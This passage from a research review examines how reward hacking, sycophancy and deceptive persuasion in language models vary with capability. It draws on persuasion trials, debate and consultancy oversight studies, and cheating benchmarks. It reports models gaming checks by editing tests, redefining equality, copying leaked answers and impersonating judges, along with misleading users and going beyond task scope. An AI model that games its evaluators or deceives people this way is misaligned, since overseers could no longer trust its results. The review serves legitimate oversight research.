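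This is the clearest case of an exploit fitted to the individual evaluator. The variant with colours shows that a model can learn such an exploit without understanding people, because training can link a cue to whatever behaviour earned reward when the cue was present. When the researchers let a trained policy write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Training had not used written reasoning, so the policy had learned the exploit without planning it in writing.

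With 2% of users susceptible, published tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the exploit, because the trained policy scored no differently from the original model. The researchers then tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but as with other patched evaluators, a less obvious exploit replaced the crude one. The policy learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

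Williams and colleagues varied model size by repeating the training with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased after training in all three. But they tuned these runs less carefully and didn't rate how elaborate the behaviour was, so the comparison provides little evidence about sophistication.

The simulated users are a serious limitation. The researchers decided which users were susceptible, what those users would reward and which cue would identify them. Real users may give only faint cues, and their thumbs up may depend on many things besides flattery. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and say that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to single out a small group of exploitable evaluators if a usable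 cue exists, but it does not show how many real users belong to such a group. The incentive itself is well established, since even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the reading result, accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

No published experiment appears to have trained current models of several sizes on real people's approval and then measured how often those people were wrong. Some work from late 2026 comes close. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) examines how fine-tuning and preference optimization affect persuasion, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines how users evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks. The best evidence on capability comes from persuasion trials, which compare many models on real people but usually don't train the models on those people's reactions. Experiments on debate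 and consultancy also use human judges, but those judges are trying to find the right answer with an adviser's help.

### What model size adds to persuasion

For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages about ten American political issues. They tested the messages on a sample of 25,982 adults, some of whom read a human-written message or no message instead. A message from a model of average size for the study (about 38 billion parameters) moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position.

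Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The fitted effect rises by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). In direct comparisons, the leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

The larger models seemed to owe their advantage to basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored task completion, meaning whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion, and after they adjusted for it, the effect of model size shrank towards zero. The leading models already had perfect task completion scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from size.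 However, they had not planned this analysis in advance. The apparent ceiling also applies to ordinary chat models, with no training in persuasion, writing a single message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports a much larger set of trials, which used conversations instead of a single message. In these trials, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, and at least a third of its effect remained a month later.

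Larger models again did steadily but modestly better. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training added 1.6 points, or 1.8 among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned identically. Size had no reliable effect among models with their developers' own training, where the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computation would add under the fitted trend.

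The strongest models in these trials, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are well behind current ones. The trials also measured how much people's views changed, which is closer to measuring an exploit's effect than its sophistication. A stronger model might produce the same average change using subtler methods, and these results wouldn't show the difference.

### Selecting replies for their effect on people

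One part of the 2025 trials did select replies for their effect on real people. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling with a reward model for persuasion. Choosing from 12 candidates is weak selection, since the resulting distribution of replies has a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 nats from the model's original distribution.

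Hackenburg and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, the closest thing to a test of how policy size matters under selection on human reactions. Selection added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasive effect across the two sizes. It raised the 8B model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Across the developers' own models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. If so, the smaller gain for these stronger models is not evidence about whether the people talking to them were harder to persuade.

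Successful replies mostly contained many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to offer facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from psychology that sound more skilful did worse than that instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views and experiences. Using the reward model to select replies also increased the number of claims the Llama models made, by slightly more than one per conversation.

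The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points among the Llama models. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer version to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Among the identically fine-tuned models, larger ones were more accurate, but more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one of the studies were inaccurate, about the same as for the fine-tuned 8B model.

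The false claims may not have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told the 405B model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims added nothing to persuasiveness once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a deliberate strategy.

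Making a long series of claims is much like padding, because it works on most topics and requires no knowledge of the listener. Writing relevant claims does take more skill than writing extra words. Selecting for real changes of belief therefore favoured a general habit, even in a model with 405 billion parameters. But selecting from only 12 candidates per turn was very unlikely to find a rare strategy.

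Tailoring replies to the individual added little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model the person's views, fine-tuning it on personal data and training the reward model on such data. The average benefit was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1. In the simulated experiment, by contrast, the whole gain came from fitting the exploit to the user. Both results could be right, because a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would also rise by 0.4 points. Researchers would have to look for such a group directly to find out whether it exists.

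### Deception against paid human persuaders

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these trials can't show how often persuasion leads people to wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers, covering general knowledge, illusions and forecasts. Of 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

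People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 78% when a human argued for the right answer and to 82% when Claude did. It fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the paid human persuaders. Still, quiz takers chose Claude's wrong answer only 46% of the time, and some of them would have chosen it without being persuaded.

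A second study compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first, using only the question types the studies shared. DeepSeek was no better than the human persuaders overall, but it was better at deception, winning agreement with wrong answers 35% of the time, compared with 28% for the humans. Comparing two models from different developers isn't enough to establish a trend with capability.

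Claude's messages averaged 70 words per question, against 14 for people, and required a higher reading level. Once the statistical analysis included other features, length did not reliably explain Claude's advantage. The feature that did was the use of words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive, so a confident tone can't be the whole explanation. Expressing certainty is also among the simplest persuasive tricks, and it requires no knowledge of the person or the question.

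Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than people but lost about 1 point per question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers, where agreement fell by 1.6 points per question. Later agreement with Claude fell from 73% to 61% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite its arguments. Human persuaders showed no similar decline. People can therefore become harder to fool within ten questions, but they need some chance to notice that they are being misled. A rater who sees one answer from each model and never learns whether it was right has no such chance.

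## Debate and consultancy experiments

In debate and consultancy experiments, an adviser tries to persuade a judge to accept an answer that the researchers already know is right or wrong. Researchers designed these experiments to study how people could supervise AI models that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. Researchers can also use them to study how exploits change with capability, by making the adviser more persuasive in stages while keeping the same judge.

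### A judge who has not read the story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the set of reading questions from Wen and colleagues' RLHF study. The judge sees a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. The advisers have the full text and argue in writing. They can quote short passages, which software checks against the original. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, so half of all consultants argue for the wrong one. In debate, two advisers can attack each other's claims.

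A consultant with the wrong answer can succeed only by getting the judge to believe something false, so its success rate is a direct measure of persuasive falsehood. Consultants with the right answer provide a comparison, because a judge who accepts everything will accept them too. Write c for the share of right-answer consultants who convince the judge and w for the share of wrong-answer consultants who do. Then

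approval = (c + w)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2

Training on the judge's verdicts would reward approval. If consultants arguing for right and wrong answers become more convincing by the same amount, approval rises and accuracy stays the same. Accuracy falls only if those arguing for wrong answers gain more.

### People as advisers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Nineteen people, including 12 members of the New York University debate team, served as advisers and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though judges could ask questions, decided when to stop and knew that the consultant might be lying.

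GPT-4 was much worse at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that judges could spot a clumsy lie, but never fully lost their doubts about an honest consultant. GPT-4's honesty training may have limited its ability to deceive, and a better prompt might have elicited more skill.

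The human consultants who misled judges mostly did so by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In only 8%, rhetoric and style swayed the judge. To hide the evidence, a consultant has to know which passages settle the question and avoid revealing them when the judge asks about them. This strategy takes several steps, is specific to the story and is hard to detect during the conversation, although anyone with the story could expose it. The percentages come from only about 25 mistakes, and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between debate and consultancy.

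GPT-4's weak results no longer show what models can do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted their attitudes 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 5.6 points more than laypeople who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. But these policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the results don't show how often a current model would persuade a judge to accept a false answer.

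### Making the advisers more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made language-model advisers more persuasive in two ways. With best-of-n, the adviser wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that had not read the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. With critique and refinement, another model wrote several criticisms of a draft, the same selector chose the most helpful, and the adviser used it to rewrite the draft. Best-of-n worked better, though its gains levelled off after about 16 versions.

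To rate the debaters, the researchers entered 20 of them in a tournament, made up of four language models with different amounts of optimization. Debaters argued both sides of each question, so nobody gained from drawing the easier answer. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, in which a lead of D points implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Averaged over several model judges, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, both with best-of-16. The 201-point lead implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them. The model affected the rating more than the optimization method did.

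Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model then debated each other on new questions, the judge chose correctly more often if the model had a higher rating.

With consultants, however, the judge's accuracy fell as n increased, and consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. The table shows accuracy with the most optimized advisers, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

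| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human figures come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues read through the mistakes and found that GPT-4-Turbo deceived people in much the same way as the debate students had. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant, which quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. In another 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer despite seeing no plausible evidence.

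In a separate experiment with human judges, consultants based on the less capable Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were clearly less convincing than those based on GPT-4-Turbo. This is some of the best evidence that a more capable model convinces people of more falsehoods when it tries, though the experiments used different questions and different amounts of optimization. The two weaker models were about equally persuasive to people, even though model judges had rated Claude 2.1 far above GPT-3.5, so ratings from model judges are an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

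The rules of the experiment may also explain why the deception was so elaborate. The model judges preferred longer arguments, even weaker ones, so the researchers set strict word limits. They also marked every quotation that didn't match the story, which made inventing evidence risky. When advisers argued without quotations, model judges were less accurate in both protocols. Because the rules mostly prevented padding and invented quotations, selective quotation was one of the few ways left to mislead the judge. Without a word limit, an adviser might have won with a much cruder method.

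### Why the two slopes differ

The two formulas explain much of the contrast between debate and consultancy. Since c can't exceed 100%, a judge's accuracy in consultancy can't exceed 150% minus the approval rate. A judge who agrees with the consultant half the time could in principle be right every time, but a judge who agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. A later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), points out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with those consultants had to be below 60%.

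Khan and colleagues give a related explanation for the fall in accuracy. Their models had already learned through RLHF to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so optimization had more room to improve the incorrect arguments. The fall therefore doesn't prove that optimization generally helps arguments for incorrect answers more. But it does illustrate a realistic risk of training on approval, because once a policy convinces its evaluator of nearly all its correct answers, it can gain much more approval only by convincing the evaluator of its incorrect ones.

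Debate has no such ceiling, because when two copies of a model debate, one always wins and average approval stays at 50% however persuasive the model becomes. Both sides can use a trick that works equally well for any answer, such as a confident tone, so it gives neither a lasting advantage. Optimization can raise accuracy only through something that helps the right side more. When the story is hidden, that something is evidence, because the story contains more support for the right answer.

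### Other subjects and other judges

The rising slope in debate is less reliable than it appears in the table. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both protocols on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But more persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and when the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow. Choosing the best of four arguments gave the debaters higher ratings but hardly changed the judge's accuracy. The strong trend that Khan and colleagues found may depend on debaters being able to quote a text that the judge cannot see, because those quotations can settle the question.

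According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the probability of successful oversight depends on the difference in capability between a possibly misaligned model and its overseer. In the 2024 experiments with four judges, this gap did not have a simple effect. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than on its own, probably because it could not follow the arguments well enough to learn from them. On questions without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, but a judge as strong as the debaters did worse after reading the debate than when it answered directly.

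Whether debate helps a judge may depend more on how the critic and judge differ in a specific capability than on the overall gap between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge's general capability did not predict whether debate would help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, without hidden text or checked quotations. The model argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and the study collected 507 human judgments across several protocols. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but went from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. The consultancy result could mean either that right and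 wrong arguments were about equally persuasive or that neither had much effect. The people who read debates started well below chance, so part of their improvement may have been a drift back towards 50%.

Advice from a strong model also made a model judge less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 84% of the time before a consultancy and 77% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debates, though that decline was not statistically significant, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. The consultant was wrong half of the time by design, so a judge that already knew most of the answers had more chances to be misled than corrected.

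### What a trained consultant learned

In all of these experiments, the researchers prompted the models to persuade but never trained them on the results. Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that could read the whole story. They first taught it the format using transcripts from human advisers and GPT-4, then used a version of DPO to make it favour speeches that won more confidence from a judge. They trained one copy for debate and another for consultancy.

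The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made persuading it too easy.

Consultancy training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to about half (the paper gives both 50% and 52%). The judge's accuracy showed no clear trend, which implies that consultants with right and wrong answers gained about equally. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy fall. Accuracy averaged 68% over training. If it was 68% at both the start and the end, the formulas show the consultant's success rate rising from 54% to about 69% for right answers and nearly doubling, from 18% to about a third, for wrong ones.

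The consultant achieved this with habits that look mostly like simple tricks. It used 70% fewer quoted words than before training, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Such repetition takes little skill and works on any story. But the habits seem to have been fitted to this particular judge. When GPT-4o judged the speeches, its verdicts on different versions of the consultant had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trained judge's, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

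Debate training produced the opposite habits. The debater used 96% more quoted words than before, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

Refutation contributed little to this result. Single-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, led to verdicts just as accurate as two-round debates. Even with the trained consultants, the judge was right 75% of the time when it saw a speech for each answer, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with one consultant. Seeing both sides was therefore enough to recover most of the difference. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that showing the judge both sides during training also made unsupported claims less rewarding, because such claims look weak next to a speech with better evidence.

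Elaborate deception in these studies therefore came from people and from GPT-4-Turbo acting on instructions, while the consultant trained through selection repeated itself. Capability might explain the difference, since an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to plan around the evidence in a long story. The method might also explain it, because an instructed consultant tries to hide the evidence, whereas one trained through selection learns to do so only if it happens to produce a speech that hides it. Arnesen and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

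### From an assigned answer to ordinary training

Much of the models' skill in these experiments comes from their instructions. Khan and colleagues found that their advisers often conceded when told to argue for a wrong answer, and had to revise the prompts to reduce this. In ordinary training, the policy isn't told to argue for a wrong answer. It picks its own answer, so training can reinforce a persuasive falsehood only if one appears among the policy's samples.

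Letting a policy choose its answer favours honesty whenever the truth is easier to defend. On the estimates above, the trained consultant convinced the judge of right answers about twice as often as wrong ones. A policy that knew both answers and could choose between them would therefore earn about twice the reward by telling the truth, and would mostly learn to answer correctly. Consultancy assigns answers at random, so it shows what happens on questions the policy gets wrong, but greatly exaggerates how often that happens if the policy is usually right.

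In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, which is closer to ordinary training. They kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the answer the model would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. A sincere mistake can therefore be as persuasive as a correct answer, and training on such verdicts would reinforce both. But the researchers reused sessions in which they had told the consultant to persuade, so the experiment removes only one of the two artificial features.

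The selector in Khan and colleagues' best-of-n experiment had no access to the story or the correct answer, and it did no planning. It picked the arguments that looked most convincing, which helped wrong answers more than right ones. Blind selection on a judge's preferences can therefore make falsehoods more persuasive, given a supply of arguments for them, but in this experiment the supply came from a model that was already arguing for the wrong answer. Best-of-16 is also a shallow search. A clever argument that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of being among 16 samples, so the selected arguments were mostly ones that the model produces often.

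In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, tested best-of-n without assigned answers. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, then simulated selection with a weaker open model as the judge. Choosing from up to 20 solutions raised the judge's approval on the programming problems but made the chosen solution less likely to be correct. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A strong model's ordinary attempts can therefore include incorrect solutions that a weak judge rates above correct ones, but whether those solutions get selected depends on the task.

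Adding a critic removed the fall in accuracy on the programming problems, and optimizing the critic as well made no measurable difference. The experiment doesn't show how sophisticated the convincing errors were. Arcadia Alignment also warns that best-of-n treats every question separately, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't reveal an exploit that spreads because it works on all the questions.

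*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, without assigning it wrong answers to defend. The reward was the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and they used the correct answers only to measure progress. Accuracy rose at first, then declined while approval kept rising.

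The policy learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an opposing debater. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Impersonating the judge requires some awareness of the judge, which the published prompt for the solver mentions. Otherwise the trick is crude, because it takes one step, works on any problem and is obvious to anyone who reads the solution. Selection on approval still produced this trick even though the policy was far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter consultant from 2024.

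An experiment with a fifth of the training data suggests why. The policy's mathematical skills carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to please the judge declined much less. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Debate training on the same problems avoided most of this. The same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training on approval alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. But the critic exploited the judge too, in a crude way. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing very long replies. The researchers had to cap its replies at 150 words or fewer, and they think exploiting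 the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such limits.

The critic's methods also depended on how good the judge was. Against the standard judge, it mostly pointed out steps the solver had skipped or quibbled over ambiguous wording. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and putting words in capitals. The policy started from the same model in both cases. Cruder exploits worked against the weaker judge, just as a better verifier had pushed Kirchner and colleagues' prover towards subtler errors.

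Kenton and colleagues also tested deception by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy then held up well when a critic was present. In another run, they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. At first the critic was vague and often missed obvious mistakes. Later in training it invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them.

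## Comparing released models on the same tests

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained or prompted a few models under conditions they controlled. In a benchmark, researchers give finished models from several developers the same tasks and count how often each one cheats. This lets them test much stronger models than they could train themselves. But they don't control how the developers trained those models, and seldom know the details, so a difference in cheating between two models may have little to do with capability.

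Seven comparisons published between October 2025 and July 2026 differ on whether stronger models cheat more, partly because the researchers counted different things as cheating.

### Shortcuts alongside an honest solution

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman ran 13 models as agents that could use a command line and edit files. The tasks included cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Every task had an honest solution, but the agents could also reach some of the grading files, as they can in many public benchmarks. Thaman's software logged every command and checked the log against rules for six types of exploit:

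- copying answers from leaked files
- tampering with the code or settings that determine the score
- skipping required steps and faking their results
- satisfying a weak format check with almost no content
- writing special cases for the visible tests
- stalling or crashing the evaluation

Exploit rates across the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Task success explains little of this variation, since its correlation with exploit rate is only about 0.26. For example, o3 used an exploit 11.8% of the time, although it succeeded on nearly the same share of tasks as Opus 4.5 (87.9% versus 88.5%). Without the two Claude 4.5 models, the correlation would be about 0.61, so whether the results look like a capability trend depends largely on two models from one developer.

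The sample is large enough that the main contrast, between o3 and Opus 4.5, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each model attempted 10 versions of each of four kinds of task, plus 35 chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones. If each version covered all six steps of its task, each model had 275 scored results, which fits the confidence intervals in the paper. On that count, o3 used about 32 exploits and Opus 4.5 used none.

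The smaller figures are much less reliable. GPT-4o's rate of 0.9% and DeepSeek-V3's rate of 0.6% each represent about two exploits. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on each kind of task, but each kind has about 70 results, so those rates would mean less than one exploit each.

The four models with low but non-zero exploit rates mostly copied leaked answers, while o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero mostly skipped steps or tampered. Copying a leaked answer requires little knowledge of the evaluator. In one case, an agent searching a log noticed a file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two commands instead of the eight or so needed to do the task honestly. Skipping steps can require more knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read a checking script, saw that it never opened the file containing the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

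But the models with low exploit rates produced only about eight exploits in this comparison, against about 130 for the five reasoning models. The classification method may also exaggerate the contrast. When a run involved several types of exploit, Thaman classified it by the most serious type and ranked tampering highest, so a run in which a model copied a leaked answer and also edited the grader would count as tampering. Even the exploits that required more knowledge of the evaluator took less work than the honest solution.

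A programming benchmark with tests that agents could read and edit gave lower rates on ordinary problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and checked for edited test files and programs with stored answers. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 stored answers once and Claude Sonnet 4 three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though it altered the test script once. The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. On those, GPT-5 stored answers for four problems, Claude Sonnet 4 for three and Gemini 2.5 Pro for two.

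In a May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the exploit rate fell as capability rose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated unusually often on the sound problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often than Sonnet 3.7 on the faulty ones. Nine problems are too few to rank models reliably, but the large increase in cheating on the faulty problems fits the idea that models cheat more when honest work earns less.

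The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules. A language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged violations. All five models cheated at times, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

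| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no trend in cheating rates with capability and attributes much of the variation to training methods, including alignment training. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, which fits that explanation. But all five were frontier models, so the comparison covers a narrow range of capability and could easily miss a trend that appears across a wider one. AISI also treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating.

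The cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried more than one of these methods in a single attempt. AISI didn't rate how elaborate the methods were, but it warns that stronger models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often.

### How far a model will look for an exploit

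One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied directly how hard an exploit was to find. Five models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with access to a set of files that included the secret word. There were six levels of difficulty:

| Level | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the starting folder, at a location given in the prompt |
| 1 | In the starting folder, among other files |
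| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a denser set of folders and decoys |
| 5 | As level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Each model played 30 times at each level. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer every time at level 0 and never in the 150 games at the higher levels. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also found the answer at higher levels, but less often as the hiding place became harder to reach.

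Qwen and Kimi probably had the ability. Moving from level 0 to level 1 requires only one extra command, to list the files in the current folder. In other games from the same benchmark, Qwen read a hidden solution in 12% of its runs, and Kimi opened a hidden file containing its opponent's private instructions in 31%.

But the experiment doesn't cleanly measure willingness to cheat either. Both models used the answer whenever the prompt told them where it was, which they may have interpreted as permission. The prompt did not forbid reading other files. How readily a model looks for an exploit therefore best explains the difference between level 0 and level 1. Ability probably matters more at level 5, where a model has to find two files and work out that one decrypts the other.

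In a separate test, three of the models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. So a test with a single short game could miss a model that cheats regularly in longer tasks.

The wider leaderboard, which covers 12 models and 21 games, gives little sign that stronger models cheat more. The correlation between a model's average exploit rate and its rate of winning without exploits is about 0.3, and drops below 0.1 without the weakest player, Gemma 4. The ranking also depends on the exploit. o3 read hidden solutions in 29% of runs but never read its opponent's instructions, which GLM-5.1 did in 60% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a more intrusive exploit, writing text into its opponent's prompt, in 31% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. GPT-5.4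 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are strong models like Gemini but almost never did this, so capability alone doesn't explain it.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. They took problems from two public benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that should return 2 for a certain input, while the test required 3. The prompt told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test, so any program that passed must have cheated.

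With one expected result changed in each problem, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. Stronger models generally passed more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The study also gives some of the best evidence that models can cheat at similar rates by very different means. On SWE-bench problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 also used three other methods, each in more than 14% of cases. They wrote special cases for the test, made programs that gave different answers on repeated calls, and redefined what it meant for two values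 to be equal.

In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so a test could compare it with two different words and find a match both times. o3 went further by creating objects that were unequal at first and became equal after the test had compared them in another way. These exploits required close knowledge of the test, whereas a model that edits the test needs to change only a line or two. This difference in method was between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, which were broadly similar in capability, so it may reflect training more than ability. Anthropic's models may also have had less need for elaborate methods because they were more willing to break the rule against editing tests.

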